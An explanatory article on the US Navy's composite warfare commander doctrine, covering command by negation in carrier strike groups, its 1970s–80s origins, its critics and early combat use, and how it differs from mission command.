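# Command by negation in the US Navy's composite warfare commander doctrine

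## Who commands what in a US carrier strike group

The composite warfare commander doctrine is the US Navy's method of dividing command of a force at sea. The admiral in charge assigns each kind of warfare, such as air defense or hunting submarines, to a subordinate officer. That officer acts on delegated authority and reports what he is doing, and the admiral intervenes only to stop or change the action. The Navy calls this command by negation, and allied navies call it command by veto. The Navy developed the arrangement in the 1970s and 1980s, and its carrier strike groups still use it.

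Suppose a cruiser's radar detects a missile heading for an aircraft carrier some miles away. The cruiser's captain, who commands air defense for the whole force as well as his own ship, orders his crew to shoot the missile down and reports the order by radio. The admiral, aboard the carrier, says nothing, and the crew fires. The captain does not need the admiral's permission. Under the Navy's manual on composite warfare, Navy Warfare Publication 3-56, a subordinate acts without delay and keeps the commander informed "with the expectation that silence is consent" (quoted in Beck, *Addressing Counterspace Doctrine through Naval Composite Warfare*, 2020).

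### The ships and aircraft

A rear admiral commands a carrier strike group, which consists of an aircraft carrier, the wing of aircraft that flies from it and the warships that escort it. A typical example is Carrier Strike Group 9, which in February 2026 comprised the carrier Theodore Roosevelt, Carrier Air Wing 11, the cruiser Chosin and Destroyer Squadron 23, according to the U.S. Navy (2026). A destroyer squadron is a set of destroyers under one captain, traditionally called the "commodore", but each ship has its own commanding officer who runs it. Other groups have a more varied escort. DVIDS's *USS Michael Monsoor (DDG 1001) Holds Change of Command* lists two destroyers of newer types in Carrier Strike Group 1, along with a cruiser and a destroyer squadron.

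The air wing includes fighters that also attack surface targets, electronic attack jets, radar surveillance planes, transports and helicopters, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016). The Navy has replaced some of these types since then. The fighters and surveillance planes matter for air defense because a ship's own radar cannot follow a low-flying missile beyond the horizon.

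Carrier strike groups may soon vary more in composition. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, wants forces tailored to the task instead of the standard group, as Breaking Defense reported in *Navy advances plans to reshuffle traditional carrier strike group model* (2026). The command arrangement does not depend on a fixed set of ships. An admiral may set it up whenever, and to whatever extent, the force and the threat require.

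### The admiral's two roles

That latitude comes from current joint doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018, last changed in 2021). The officer in tactical command (OTC) is the senior officer present who is eligible to take command, or someone to whom that officer has delegated tactical command. The composite warfare commander (CWC) directs the force's defense through subordinate warfare commanders.

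In a carrier strike group, one admiral usually serves as both OTC and CWC. When a task group operates alone, its commander is the OTC. The commander of a task force is normally also the CWC, though he may appoint a subordinate instead. Splitting the roles is more natural in a large force, where one OTC may oversee two CWCs, each responsible for the waters around his own ships.

The distinction still matters when one admiral holds both titles, because he delegates more in one role than in the other. As OTC, he keeps close control of power projection, including strikes against targets ashore, and of certain sea control operations. As CWC, he coordinates the response to threats against the force and delegates much of that work.

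The CWC can also delegate less. According to the United States Naval Reserve Intelligence Program's *Ready-for-Sea Handbook*, a post-Cold War training text, he might keep direct control of one or more kinds of warfare, and tight rules on the use of force might require him to control his ships more closely. A group could therefore be under tighter control on a tense peacetime patrol than at war. The handbook also lists what a CWC needs to follow events: communications to pass information, displays to hold it and a watch staff to interpret it. If he lacks any of these, he still has the legal power to overrule a subordinate but may not know when to use it.

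### The warfare commanders

A warfare commander controls weapons or sensors across the entire force for one kind of fighting. The Joint Chiefs provide for five such posts: air and missile defense, antisubmarine warfare, surface warfare, strike, and information operations. When the workload is manageable, the admiral can give both surface and antisubmarine warfare to one officer, the sea combat commander. Enos (2016) therefore counts four posts in *Person or Platform*, a Naval War College paper. The Joint Chiefs assume that an admiral who assigns a warfare function also delegates the command and control it requires.

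The table lists the current posts beside their older titles. The two-letter call signs come from the *Ready-for-Sea Handbook*. Officers say them in the phonetic alphabet, so AW is "Alfa Whiskey".

| Present post | Older title and call sign | Usual holder | Usual station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite warfare commander | Same title, AB | The strike group's admiral | Carrier |
| Air and missile defense commander | Antiair, later air, warfare commander, AW | Captain of a cruiser, increasingly of a destroyer | That captain's own ship |
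| Sea combat commander | Surface warfare commander, AS; antisubmarine, later undersea, warfare commander, AX | Commander of the destroyer squadron | Carrier |
| Strike warfare commander | Same title, AP | Commander of the air wing | Carrier |
| Information warfare commander | Command and control warfare commander, AQ | A dedicated information warfare officer | Carrier |

The air and missile defense commander (AMDC) defends the group against aircraft, cruise missiles and, unless the admiral appoints someone else, ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs give the AMDC tactical control of the ships assigned to air defense, which includes the authority to station them and direct their movements. The AMDC also orders the launch of alert aircraft and assigns patrol stations to the fighters on defensive duty. Enos counts 30 unclassified AMDC functions in the 2010 edition of the Navy's manual, including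 the criteria for identifying contacts and the authority to release weapons.

The AMDC, too, exercises command by negation over every air-defense action that another unit starts. A destroyer captain may engage an incoming missile and the AMDC may stop him, just as the admiral may stop the AMDC. Having an AMDC does not relieve other units of self-defense. "Every ship has to defend itself to some extent," Caudle told reporters in 2025, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Details Destroyer Modifications to Fill Cruiser Gap*.

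For decades the post went to the captain of a Ticonderoga-class cruiser, mainly because of the ship. The Navy's manual recommends the most capable or experienced air-defense ship, and a cruiser has more room for the staff and more equipment. Enos counts 20 consoles in its control room, against 16 in an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that the cruiser Gettysburg, for example, deployed in September 2024 as the air and missile defense ship of the Harry S. Truman group.

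Enos thought this a poor way to choose a commander. A cruiser captain must also look after maintenance, damage control and the crew's welfare, and may arrive with little experience of air defense. He pointed out that a carrier's captain does not direct strike warfare just because the aircraft fly from his ship. Enos found nothing in the manual that required the AMDC to be a ship's commanding officer, and he proposed giving the job to someone with no other duties. The Navy still gives it to a ship's commanding officer, but now on a different type of ship.

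The cruisers are wearing out. When the Theodore Roosevelt group's cruiser could not make its 2024 deployment, the Navy moved the air-defense team to the destroyer Daniel Inouye, whose captain took over as air defense commander, according to TWZ's *Older Destroyers Taking On Navy Air Defense Commander Role*. Destroyers are often led by a commander, one rank below captain, but the Navy puts a full captain in charge of a destroyer with this duty. The Navy also adds people and equipment. For example, the Winston S. Churchill received an additional department head and more terminals before it became the first Atlantic Fleet destroyer of its type to deploy in the role.

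These ships are a stopgap. Flight III destroyers, the newest version of the Arleigh Burke class, will succeed the cruisers under a May 2026 Navy shipbuilding plan described in Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Future USS Ted Stevens Reaches Norfolk*. The first, the Jack H. Lucas, is to serve as a carrier group's AMDC ship but was still in operational testing in August 2026, according to Iman's *Quantum leap in lethality* (2026).

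The destroyer squadron's commander normally serves as **sea combat commander**. He defends the group against ships and submarines, stations the vessels assigned to him and can order the group's aircraft to launch against a hostile ship. He works from the carrier, which has the space and communications he needs. Doerr (1986) observed in *CWC Revisited* that a squadron commander was liable to object when told that his battle station belonged in the carrier, even though communications in most destroyers had remained very limited.

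**Strike.** The air wing's commander normally directs attacks by the carrier's aircraft and by land-attack missiles from the escorts. According to the handbook, the strike warfare commander set the general policy for strikes, although the admiral could keep the post himself. This fits the OTC's closer control of offensive operations.

The **information warfare commander** manages the group's use of the electromagnetic spectrum and tries to disrupt the enemy's. The older version of the job described in the handbook covered intelligence sensors, deception plans, and restrictions on radar and radio emissions, which can give away a ship's position. It is now a separate post in the group's leadership. For example, a November 2020 entry on the U.S. Navy's *USS Gettysburg (CG 64)* page names the Gerald R. Ford group's information warfare commander alongside its air wing, destroyer squadron and AMDC.

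The AMDC is the only warfare commander who does not work aboard the carrier, a retired warship captain told TWZ, and officers have long debated whether the AMDC should move aboard. The admiral can walk over to question the officer in charge of sea combat or strike, but usually has to rely on radio and a shared display to talk with the AMDC, who has the least time to make decisions.

### Commanders, coordinators and shared ships

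Functional group commanders come below the warfare commanders and use part of the force for a narrower task. A screen commander, for example, arranges escorts around a carrier or convoy. If the admiral authorizes it, they too may start action on their own, subject to his veto.

Coordinators manage resources that several commanders want. Unlike the commanders, they carry out tasks but do not initiate them. For example, the sea combat commander may want a helicopter to investigate a possible submarine while another officer wants it for a different search. The helicopter element coordinator plans the flights and makes an aircraft available, but does not decide on his own to attack the submarine. Other coordinators handle the carrier's aircraft, airspace, submarines and the common record of contacts. One person can be both a commander and a coordinator, as in the handbook, where the undersea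 warfare commander often doubled as helicopter coordinator.

Commanders also share ships. As Stepp explained in *Composite Warfare Doctrine* (2015), a cruiser assigned to surface warfare may also have to support the antisubmarine and air defense commanders. Different officers can control different weapons and sensors aboard one ship, but only one may direct its movements. The handbook noted that commanders may give the same ship several tasks without settling which comes first. The CWC then has to choose, and a decision about air defense can determine where a submarine-hunting destroyer goes.

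### The terms of naval air defense

A warship's crew builds the tactical picture and controls weapons from the combat information center (CIC), a compartment of consoles and displays. Each object on the displays has a **track**, which is a record of its position, course, speed and identity (such as friendly, unknown or hostile). The crew judges the identity and may get it wrong or revise it later.

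Identification friend or foe (**IFF**) helps identify friendly aircraft. The ship transmits a radio interrogation, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a transponder can fail. The Joint Chiefs warn that many small US and allied drones carry no IFF and closely resemble the enemy's.

**Link 16** is a radio data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and tracks, so an admiral can see the track of an aircraft that only another ship's radar has detected. People talk over **voice nets**, which are radio circuits that many stations can hear at once. An officer may hear an order on one net while a conflicting report comes in on another.

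Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, links radar, computers and missiles. The crew can set how much human action it needs to engage a target.

**Rules of engagement** are orders that set when a force may shoot. The strike group's admiral does not write all of them. In a joint operation, the overall commander normally puts one officer in charge of air operations, regional air defense and airspace, and that officer's approved fire-control orders bind the Navy's ships and aircraft as well as those of the other forces. The AMDC can act, and the admiral can let him act, only within those limits.

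Naval planners also draw zones around whatever they are protecting. In the outermost zone, the **surveillance area**, the force tries to detect everything of possible military concern. In the next zone, the **classification, identification and engagement area**, the force must identify and monitor each object and be able to engage it. Planners size this area partly by the threat's speed and by how much time the warfare commander wants for a decision. The **vital area**, at the center, extends at least as far as the distance from which the expected attacker could release a weapon. The force aims to engage a genuine threat before it enters the vital area. This may be impossible close to a coast, because the ships are already within range when they arrive.

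## Why the Navy delegated warfare authority in the 1970s and 1980s

For decades before the composite warfare doctrine, the officer in tactical command could put a special commander, Alfa Whiskey, in charge of antiair warfare, but there was no equivalent post for antisubmarine or surface warfare. After Vietnam, carrier group commanders concentrated on power projection, mainly air strikes ashore, and informally left the rest to the carrier that served as their flagship. According to *CWC Revisited*, Captain P. J. Doerr's 1986 defense of the doctrine in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, the carrier's captain was preoccupied with flight operations, so junior officers in two of the ship's compartments tracked submarines and surface ships with little guidance from anyone senior.

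Captain Stuart Landersman wanted experienced officers in charge of this work. In the late 1970s he was the Pacific Fleet's leading surface-ship expert on hunting submarines. He commanded Destroyer Squadron 23 and was the first commanding officer of the Tactical Training Group Pacific. Doerr credits him with the composite warfare concept, which extended the Alfa Whiskey model to fighting submarines and surface ships.

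### What had changed in the fleet

The Navy created a category of carriers for antisubmarine warfare in July 1953, and twenty carriers eventually held the designation, according to Patriots Point's *CVS Designation Established By Navy 1953*. These ships sailed in separate task forces, with specialized aircraft and a group commander dedicated to antisubmarine warfare. Both the carriers and the group commanders were gone after the early 1970s. The remaining carriers took on antisubmarine warfare in addition to their other missions, and the senior antisubmarine officer in the force was now usually the commodore of the destroyer squadron.

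Admiral James Holloway, the Navy's top officer from 1974 to 1978, reorganized the fleet into battle groups. He combined carriers, cruisers and submarines in single tactical units that could take on the full range of naval tasks, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Holloway, James L*. He had both the Soviet Navy and conflicts in the third world in mind. One admiral now had to manage work that separate forces had previously shared. The Navy was also buying the new Harpoon antiship missile in large numbers, and someone had to coordinate its use with attacks by the carrier's aircraft.

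Landersman's idea dates from the late 1970s, and the Navy settled the doctrine in the 1980s, the decade to which some accounts date it. Harris (1991), in *CATF, CWC, and Amphibious Doctrine*, says that the Navy introduced it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Doerr's article supports the earlier start. It reports that some antisubmarine warfare commanders were already refusing to leave their destroyers for the carrier in the late 1970s, so the post must have existed by then. In the 1980s, the Navy tested the doctrine in large exercises, added a strike warfare commander and rewrote its manuals. Commander George Galdorisi described the new manuals in the April 1986 issue of *Proceedings*, which also carried Doerr's article. Before the rewrite, a new antisubmarine commander had to piece his job together from a dozen books on classes of ship, half a dozen on aircraft and a pile of memoranda.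 The new series gave each warfare commander his own manual.

Delegating warfare authority went against a strong habit of centralization. Since 1945, American command and control had focused mainly on keeping nuclear weapons under the orders of the national leadership. In *Command and Control in the Fleet Battle Group*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Kennedy (1986) argued that this habit had spread to tactical warfare, where it did not belong. Designers kept looking for better electronics to give the commander more information. Kennedy thought the division of authority deserved as much attention, and cited the Navy's composite warfare arrangement as one of the few structures designed for tactical problems.

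### Doerr's argument for delegation

Doerr was thinking of a war with the Soviet Union, in which the Navy's maritime strategy called for forces of several carriers to take control of the Northwest Pacific and the Norwegian Sea. These forces would face submarines, groups of surface warships and land-based bombers armed with missiles, all at once or in succession.

He argues that a composite warfare commander has to delegate. Modern sensors and weapons reach so far that one commander would have to coordinate a battle across nearly the whole Norwegian Sea, and the weapons are so fast that the commander would have "tens of minutes" to make a decision. No one person, however good the staff and decision aids, could keep detailed control of a battle that large and fast.

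A naval battle could cover a large area. Soviet bombers could release their missiles from far away, so a defender who wanted to shoot down the bombers themselves had to send fighters even farther out. Submarines also had to be hunted over a wide area, with help from patrol aircraft based ashore. Doerr reported that every group he had served with was spread over hundreds of miles.

But distance alone does not make delegation necessary, because an admiral with a working radio can give orders to a ship 300 miles away. He cannot do so when the radio fails or when the force keeps silent to avoid being found. Doerr expected the first engagements to take place under severe limits on radio and radar emissions, with subordinates carrying out responses that the staff had written in advance. Kennedy also cited jamming, battle damage, and nuclear explosions, the last of which could black out radio and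 radar for several hours. In those conditions an admiral can neither direct his subordinates nor reliably overrule them. This is a stronger argument for good planning and trusted subordinates than for having the admiral supervise them as they act.

In *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians*, Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues (1992) also give speed as the reason for the doctrine. They trace the need for speed to fast aircraft with antiship missiles, and they consider the veto a logical consequence, because requiring subordinates to ask permission first would slow decisions.

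The argument about speed is convincing for air defense, since a bomber flying at 500 knots covers 250 nautical miles in half an hour. A submarine moving at 20 knots covers only 10 in that time. Finding it may take much longer, and Doerr himself wrote that planning ahead was critical to antisubmarine warfare. The case for a separate antisubmarine commander therefore depends more on expertise and workload than on speed. The exception is when a submarine fires missiles, because the threat then passes from the antisubmarine commander to the antiair commander, who has minutes to respond.

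Kennedy's thesis cites some experimental evidence, drawn from Bernard Bass's work on organizational decision-making, on how the pace of information affects decisions. In a series of simulated military decisions that Streufert ran in 1978, people decided best when new information arrived about every three minutes, and significantly worse when it arrived every two minutes or only every six.

An admiral under attack by aircraft, ships and submarines would probably receive reports much faster than that. The experiment therefore gives Doerr's third premise some support, although Kennedy does not say how large the effect was or how closely the simulation resembled a naval battle. It also suggests that delegation has limits. Delegation divides the reports among several people, but the antiair commander may still get more than he can handle in a large raid. An admiral who tries to follow all of his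 subordinates closely enough to overrule them may also be overloaded.

Together, the premises make a good case that one officer could not have run this kind of war in detail. Another reason to spread authority, which Doerr's three steps leave out, was that the enemy might sink the flagship or cut off its communications. CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, says the doctrine was meant to provide a command structure that could survive as well as react quickly.

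Doerr preferred to divide authority by kind of warfare, though he recognized that a force could also divide it by type of ship or by area. His reason was that the forces fit those warfare categories reasonably well. Cruisers, fighters and radar planes suited air defense, while frigates, patrol aircraft and attack submarines suited antisubmarine warfare. Destroyers and attack jets could handle enemy ships. Most of these units could do more than one job, but he thought each had a clear enough specialty to be given a primary commander.

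### The critics

Captain R. C. Powers criticized the doctrine in his article "Commanding the Offense" in the October 1985 *Proceedings*. He believed it was ineffective because it was defensive in nature and origin. Commander Christopher Johnson replied the next month in a letter to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1985). Johnson agreed that the doctrine often failed in practice but blamed the way it divided the work.

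The charge of defensive bias came when many officers wanted a more aggressive Navy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thinking Offensively* (1981) had argued that American naval forces were too small, and their responsibilities too wide, to wait for the Soviet Union to act. Because its three main commanders all had "anti" in their titles, the doctrine seemed to make the Navy more defensive.

Doerr answered that destroying enemy forces at sea is offensive wherever it happens. The Americans who sank the Japanese carriers at Midway were on the offensive, and he saw no reason to reserve the word for bombing targets ashore. He also pointed out that the Navy had recently added a strike warfare commander. His first point is fair, but a force can sink many ships and still let the enemy choose when and where to fight. His second point was stronger. Gillespie and colleagues, who considered the doctrine tactically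 defensive, agreed that adding a strike commander had reduced its defensive bias. Powers seems to have been right about where the doctrine came from, and the Navy was already changing it when he wrote.

Johnson raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that a naval battle divides naturally by distance. Within about 60 nautical miles of the center of the formation, ships and helicopters respond urgently to threats. Farther out, the carrier's aircraft make deliberate attacks, timed around the carrier's launches and recoveries. A single antiair commander had to manage both kinds of fighting at once, and in Johnson's view he often ended up controlling neither. Johnson wanted an aviator aboard the carrier to run the outer battle and two surface officers to run the inner battle, one responsible for air defense and the other for fighting submarines and ships.

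Doerr's article does not directly address this proposal, and the difficulty was real. A Soviet bomber belonged to the outer battle until it released its missiles, which then belonged to the inner battle. But Johnson's scheme would have introduced a handover between two commanders in the middle of a raid. The Navy continued to divide command by type of warfare.

Critics also complained of too much organization, and Doerr conceded much of this. The doctrine was meant for large forces with several carriers, but the Navy developed it in small groups with one. In such a group it often meant "too much organization and too much delegation", and many officers thought that any good admiral could manage a carrier and five escorts with his own staff. Doerr answered that the structure should be kept simple, and that even a force with several carriers would normally need only one commander for each major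 kind of warfare.

That would not have stopped the commanders from competing for ships. Galdorisi opened his article on the manuals with an imaginary planning conference where the antisubmarine and surface commanders argue over who will "own" the best destroyers. A third officer wants to park vans of electronic equipment on the flight deck of one of the destroyers, which would leave no room for its helicopter. Galdorisi expected naval readers to recognize the scene. Doerr thought such conflicts would be manageable in wartime, because more ships had only one job under the war plans than in peacetime exercises.

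The critics' last major charge was that the doctrine stifled initiative. Doerr called this false because warfare commanders passed much of the execution down to individual ships. His reply described what the procedures allowed, while Johnson was more interested in how officers used them. Johnson found it odd that so few commanders sent small groups of ships on independent tasks, and both he and Powers wanted more of this. Johnson asked whether Clarence McClusky would have found the Japanese fleet at Midway if Admiral Raymond Spruance had tightly controlled his search. On this point the critics wanted more delegation, and Johnson explicitly rejected a return to the old system in which one officer controlled everything.

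### The commodores and the allies

Some of the resistance had little to do with tactics. A destroyer commodore who became antisubmarine warfare commander had good reasons to move to the carrier, where communications were better and he could question the crews of antisubmarine planes when they landed. Several commodores stayed in their destroyers anyway. Doerr attributed this to dislike of change and attachment to the privileges of having one's own flagship. The commander of the Seventh Fleet, in the western Pacific, eventually required antisubmarine commanders to work from the carrier unless he gave them permission not to, which an officer with a good reason could get fairly easily.

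Doerr suspected that many surface officers wanted the commodore back in his traditional job of commanding the screen of escorts around the carrier. He insisted that an antisubmarine warfare commander was just as much a commander. Doerr had taken over a destroyer squadron in 1981 and directed antisubmarine warfare from the carrier Midway, and by 1986 he was chief of staff to a carrier group. He knew the arrangement firsthand, but he was also partly defending his own work.

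Allied navies also had reservations, which Doerr mentions only as one likely reason for the small number of multicarrier exercises in the Atlantic. He does not say what the reservations were or respond to them.

### The Pacific Fleet exercises

Doerr's best evidence was a series of Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985. He called them good tests and wrote that, as far as one could tell from the exercise reports, they had validated the doctrine.

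His article gives no scenarios, scores or losses for any of the three, and it does not compare the doctrine with another arrangement, such as a division by area or an admiral working through his own staff. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the commanders made faster or better decisions than they would have otherwise, how often an admiral overruled a subordinate, or whether he did so in time.

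Doerr also blamed bad exercise results on the way participants had applied the doctrine, but credited good results to the doctrine itself. He admitted that the Navy had rarely tried it in realistic conditions. The war that would have tested it never happened. The exercises show that large forces could operate under the doctrine, but they are weak evidence that it was better than the alternatives.

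### Grenada and Beirut

The Navy first used the doctrine in combat alongside an amphibious force during the 1983 invasion of Grenada. Amphibious operations had their own rules, which dated from the Second World War. Before a landing, a senior commander was supposed to issue an initiating directive naming a commander of the amphibious task force and marking out an area in which he controlled every friendly ship and aircraft, including the ships whose guns supported the troops ashore.

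Commanders had only hours to plan the Grenada operation, and nobody issued the directive. Harris recounts that the amphibious commander, a Captain Erie, never received tactical command of the gunfire ships. The admiral who had supplied them could send them elsewhere at any time.

The same amphibious force then went to Lebanon, again without a directive. In December 1983 Erie received orders not to fire on enemy artillery without permission from the officer in charge of surface warfare, who was 40 miles out to sea in the cruiser Ticonderoga. That officer had no target lists and no direct link to the people spotting targets, while Erie's force had the center that coordinated fire support. This was close to the opposite of command by negation, because the officer with the better information had to wait for a distant superior's approval.

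Harris drew on an account by the amphibious force's chief of staff, so this is largely one side's version. He mainly blamed rank, since Erie was a captain and the commander who was supposed to support him was an admiral. Gillespie and colleagues pointed out that such quarrels predated the composite warfare doctrine. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, for example, Admiral William Halsey took his fleet north to chase Japanese carriers and left the landing force exposed.

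In 1988 the Third Fleet proposed to make the amphibious commander one more warfare commander under the CWC. Many amphibious officers objected because this would put the officer responsible for the landing aboard a carrier, possibly far from the beach, and add a layer of command above the people doing the work. One Marine, a Colonel Rakow, instead proposed that the Marine commander become a "naval warlord", equal in standing to the warfare commanders. The Marine Corps Association's *MAGTF Warlords* expected many Navy officers to resist the idea.

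Harris was willing to accept something like the Third Fleet's plan in small landings, where the amphibious commander has neither the staff nor the ships to defend himself. In larger ones, he wanted the amphibious commander to control everything in his area, including his own defense. One of his objections to the proposal was that command by negation suits quick reactions, while a landing commander has to plan many details in advance, from the landing sites to the timing of gunfire, aircraft and artillery, and needs close cooperation from everyone involved.

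## What command by negation means and how it differs from mission command

The shortest definition of command by negation in US Navy doctrine is in a footnote to *Fleet Warfare* (2021), a manual for the admirals and staffs who run fleets. The footnote describes composite warfare as distributing command among several officers while their senior keeps "the ability to deny authority to any intended action signaled by a subordinate." It calls this "a nuanced form of mission command". Mission command means stating an operation's purpose and letting subordinates choose how to achieve it.

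Under this definition, the senior distributes authority in advance, so the subordinate already has it when a threat appears. The subordinate must signal what he intends to do, and the senior keeps the power to stop him. The definition also implies that the senior follows events closely enough to know when to do so.

Command by negation is distinctive because the subordinate must keep the senior officer informed so that the senior can countermand him in time. This duty to report is easy to overlook. *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command* (Virgadamo, 2019), a naval officer's thesis at the Marine Corps' staff college, describes a subordinate who exercises initiative within his commander's intent unless a higher authority negates his actions. Without the duty to report, that description would fit almost any military unit, because a senior officer can always countermand a junior one.

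The Navy's manual on composite warfare tells subordinates to act without delay and keep the commander informed, which allows them to report while acting, although the word "intended" suggests that the report comes first. The difference hardly matters when a ship needs an hour to reach a contact, but it matters a great deal when a captain is about to fire a missile, because an admiral who hears of the launch as it happens can stop only later launches.

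### A destroyer leaves its station

Suppose the sea combat commander has stationed a destroyer to guard one side of a carrier. The destroyer's crew detects a possible submarine several miles off and moving away, and the captain wants to leave his station to chase it. The admiral can overrule both the captain and the sea combat commander.

Under **direct orders**, the captain reports the contact and the sea combat commander decides what to do. He may order the captain to pursue at a given course and speed. If he gives no order, the destroyer stays where it is. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) calls this detailed control and recommends it when time is not critical, when safety depends on following procedures closely, or when restrictive rules of engagement require a senior to monitor events. Detailed control would make sense here if a friendly submarine were operating nearby.

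If the captain has to **ask permission**, he makes the plan himself but cannot carry it out until someone approves, so he must treat silence as a no. Waiting can make the submarine much harder to find. If the destroyer loses contact and the submarine moves off at 10 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square nautical miles after 15 minutes, and nearly 80 after half an hour.

In night battles in the Solomon Islands in 1942, such as Tassafaronga, American destroyer commanders had to get approval to launch torpedoes, and by the time they got it their aim was out of date, according to the U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare*. Captain Arleigh Burke later proposed putting the destroyers at the front of the formation and won authority to attack as soon as they had radar contact. His squadron did this at Empress Augusta Bay in November 1943. The torpedoes missed the large Japanese ships but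 threw the enemy force into disarray, and the Americans went on to sink a cruiser and a destroyer without losing a ship. Burke had authority to attack before the battle began, so he did not need anyone to follow his attack and approve it by silence.

The captain could instead send an **"unless otherwise directed"** (UNODIR) message, telling the sea combat commander that he will leave his station at 2:20 unless he hears otherwise. He can treat silence as approval only from 2:20. Officers also use these messages to report their intentions under command by negation, so the two overlap. But a UNODIR message concerns a single action, and an officer can send one about something he has no standing authority to do, proposing that his senior's silence count as consent. He also sets the deadline, and so decides how long the senior has to object.

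Under **command by negation**, the sea combat commander has already authorized his destroyers to pursue submarines, so a destroyer's captain turns toward a contact, reports that he is leaving, and keeps going unless someone calls him back. A good reason to call him back would be something he cannot see from his own ship, such as that the air and missile defense commander is relying on the destroyer to cover that side of the carrier, or that another escort has just left.

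Whether the captain can act on his own depends on what the senior has delegated. If his authority covers attacking submarines near his station but not leaving it, he must still ask permission to leave or send a UNODIR message. The sea combat commander might then order him after the submarine and report this to the admiral, who does not overrule it. The captain is following a direct order, but the admiral is commanding the sea combat commander by negation.

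Under **mission command**, the admiral has explained beforehand what the force is trying to do, such as getting the carrier within range of a target by dawn. The captain must decide whether chasing the submarine would help. He might pursue it because it could return in the night, or let it go because leaving would open a gap in the carrier's defenses. He can decide this with his radio off. If he can communicate, he should also tell the neighboring ships, since the U.S. Navy's 1995 doctrine emphasizes that subordinates should exchange information with each other as well as report to the senior. The admiral can still recall him, but does not need to monitor him for the arrangement to work.

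This makes the wording of the original order very important. Virgadamo points out that the Navy tells its warfare commanders to "destroy", "neutralize" or "seize" things without defining those words, whereas the Army and Marine Corps define them. The captain's decision could depend on such a word. He should probably chase this submarine if his task is to destroy submarines, but driving it away may be enough if he only has to keep them from attacking the carrier.

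The 1995 doctrine uses a famous example from the Civil War battle of Gettysburg to show what can go wrong. General Robert E. Lee told one of his corps commanders, Richard Ewell, to take a hill if he found it "practicable". Lee could not judge the condition of Ewell's troops or the difficulty of the attack, so he left the decision to Ewell. Ewell took the word to mean that he had to be certain of success, so he did not attack, and Union troops fortified the hill overnight. A veto would not have helped Lee, because it can stop a subordinate from doing the wrong thing but cannot make him act.

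### One idea or two?

In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper urging all the services to adopt mission command. He knew the Navy used the term command by negation, but considered the services' different terms "simply phrasing choices that express the same idea". The quotation appears in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (Schaub 2017), a Naval War College paper by an Army major who disagrees with that view. Schaub also quotes the 2013 edition of joint maritime doctrine, which treated the two as synonymous because both require subordinate commanders "to execute operations independently." Gary Luck, a retired general who advised the joint staff, gave the composite warfare arrangement as the Navy's example of mission command.

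This case for equivalence is correct but incomplete. Under both arrangements, a senior officer gives up the right to approve every action in advance because the officer nearest the problem can usually act sooner. Schaub objects that decentralized execution is only one feature of a system of command, and he compares the two arrangements on three others.

Schaub first compares how the two approaches deal with uncertainty. The historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organization short of information can either try to process more of it or arrange to work with less. Schaub puts mission command in the second group and command by negation in the first, because the composite warfare commander uses a large communications network to build a picture of the battle and then overrules subordinates who know less than he does.

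That describes the admiral's side of the arrangement better than the subordinate's. The destroyer captain acts on what he knows, without waiting to learn more. The admiral needs more information, because he has little reason to overrule the captain unless he knows something the captain does not. Command by negation therefore lets one officer act on limited information while another tries to gather more. The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* also uses van Creveld's distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion. It presents mission command as a way of working with less information and counts command by negation as a form of it.

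Schaub then uses the Marine Corps spectrum of command, which runs from "mission" to "detailed" command and compares systems on about 22 characteristics in seven categories. He places command by negation toward the detailed end. In his view, it has formal procedures, relies on reports up and down the hierarchy, and aims for the best solution, whereas mission command would accept a decent one carried out at once. He calls it "a combat bureaucracy". But he does not score the characteristics one by one, and he relies heavily on the claim that subordinates must seek approval.

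Schaub has firmer support when he compares how detailed the orders are. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who studied military command in the 1990s, distinguished three kinds of system. In a mission-specific system, the senior states the mission and little else, as in the German army of the Second World War or the Israeli army from the 1950s to the 1970s. In an order-specific system, the senior also prescribes how to carry it out. An objective-specific system lies between the two, delegating authority but leaving the senior able to coordinate the force. Alberts and Hayes put the postwar US Navy in this middle group. Schaub accepts that classification but thinks modern networks have since led seniors to expect more updates and reduced the judgment required of subordinates.

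This is good evidence that the Navy's system differs from the purest forms of mission command. It is also hard to reconcile with his Marine Corps comparison, because the two scales measure much the same thing, and a system in the middle of one should not be near the detailed end of the other.

Command by negation and mission command can each exist without the other. An air defense commander might use command by negation by giving his ships an exact set of responses to each kind of attack and letting them carry these out without permission, subject to his veto. The ships would then have no choice of means, so this would not be mission command. A submarine captain on a long patrol may have mission command, knowing what his admiral wants and having complete freedom to pursue it, but if he transmits nothing, the admiral has nothing to negate. Dempsey was therefore wrong to treat the difference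 as one of phrasing.

Mission command and command by negation can still work together. An admiral can explain his purpose, let his subordinates choose their means and listen for mistakes. The Air Force expects something similar of its officers. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) reproduces part of the service's 2021 basic doctrine, which tells commanders to empower subordinates through mission-type orders and "with command by negation". That wording only makes sense if the two are distinct and compatible.

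### Whether subordinates need approval

Much of Schaub's argument depends on what he calls the "default approval requirement for all action" under command by negation. If subordinates need approval for everything, the arrangement is slow and shows that their seniors do not trust them. Officers used to waiting for approval will also be badly prepared to act alone when a battle becomes too confused to control from above.

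The Navy's rule is close to the opposite, since command by negation lets a subordinate act without waiting for permission unless a superior objects. The footnote in *Fleet Warfare* is a little ambiguous, because a senior can "deny authority" either by refusing a request or by stopping an action. But under the manual on composite warfare, silence counts as consent, which removes the doubt. When Schaub first asserts the approval requirement, he cites an earlier Naval War College paper, not that manual.

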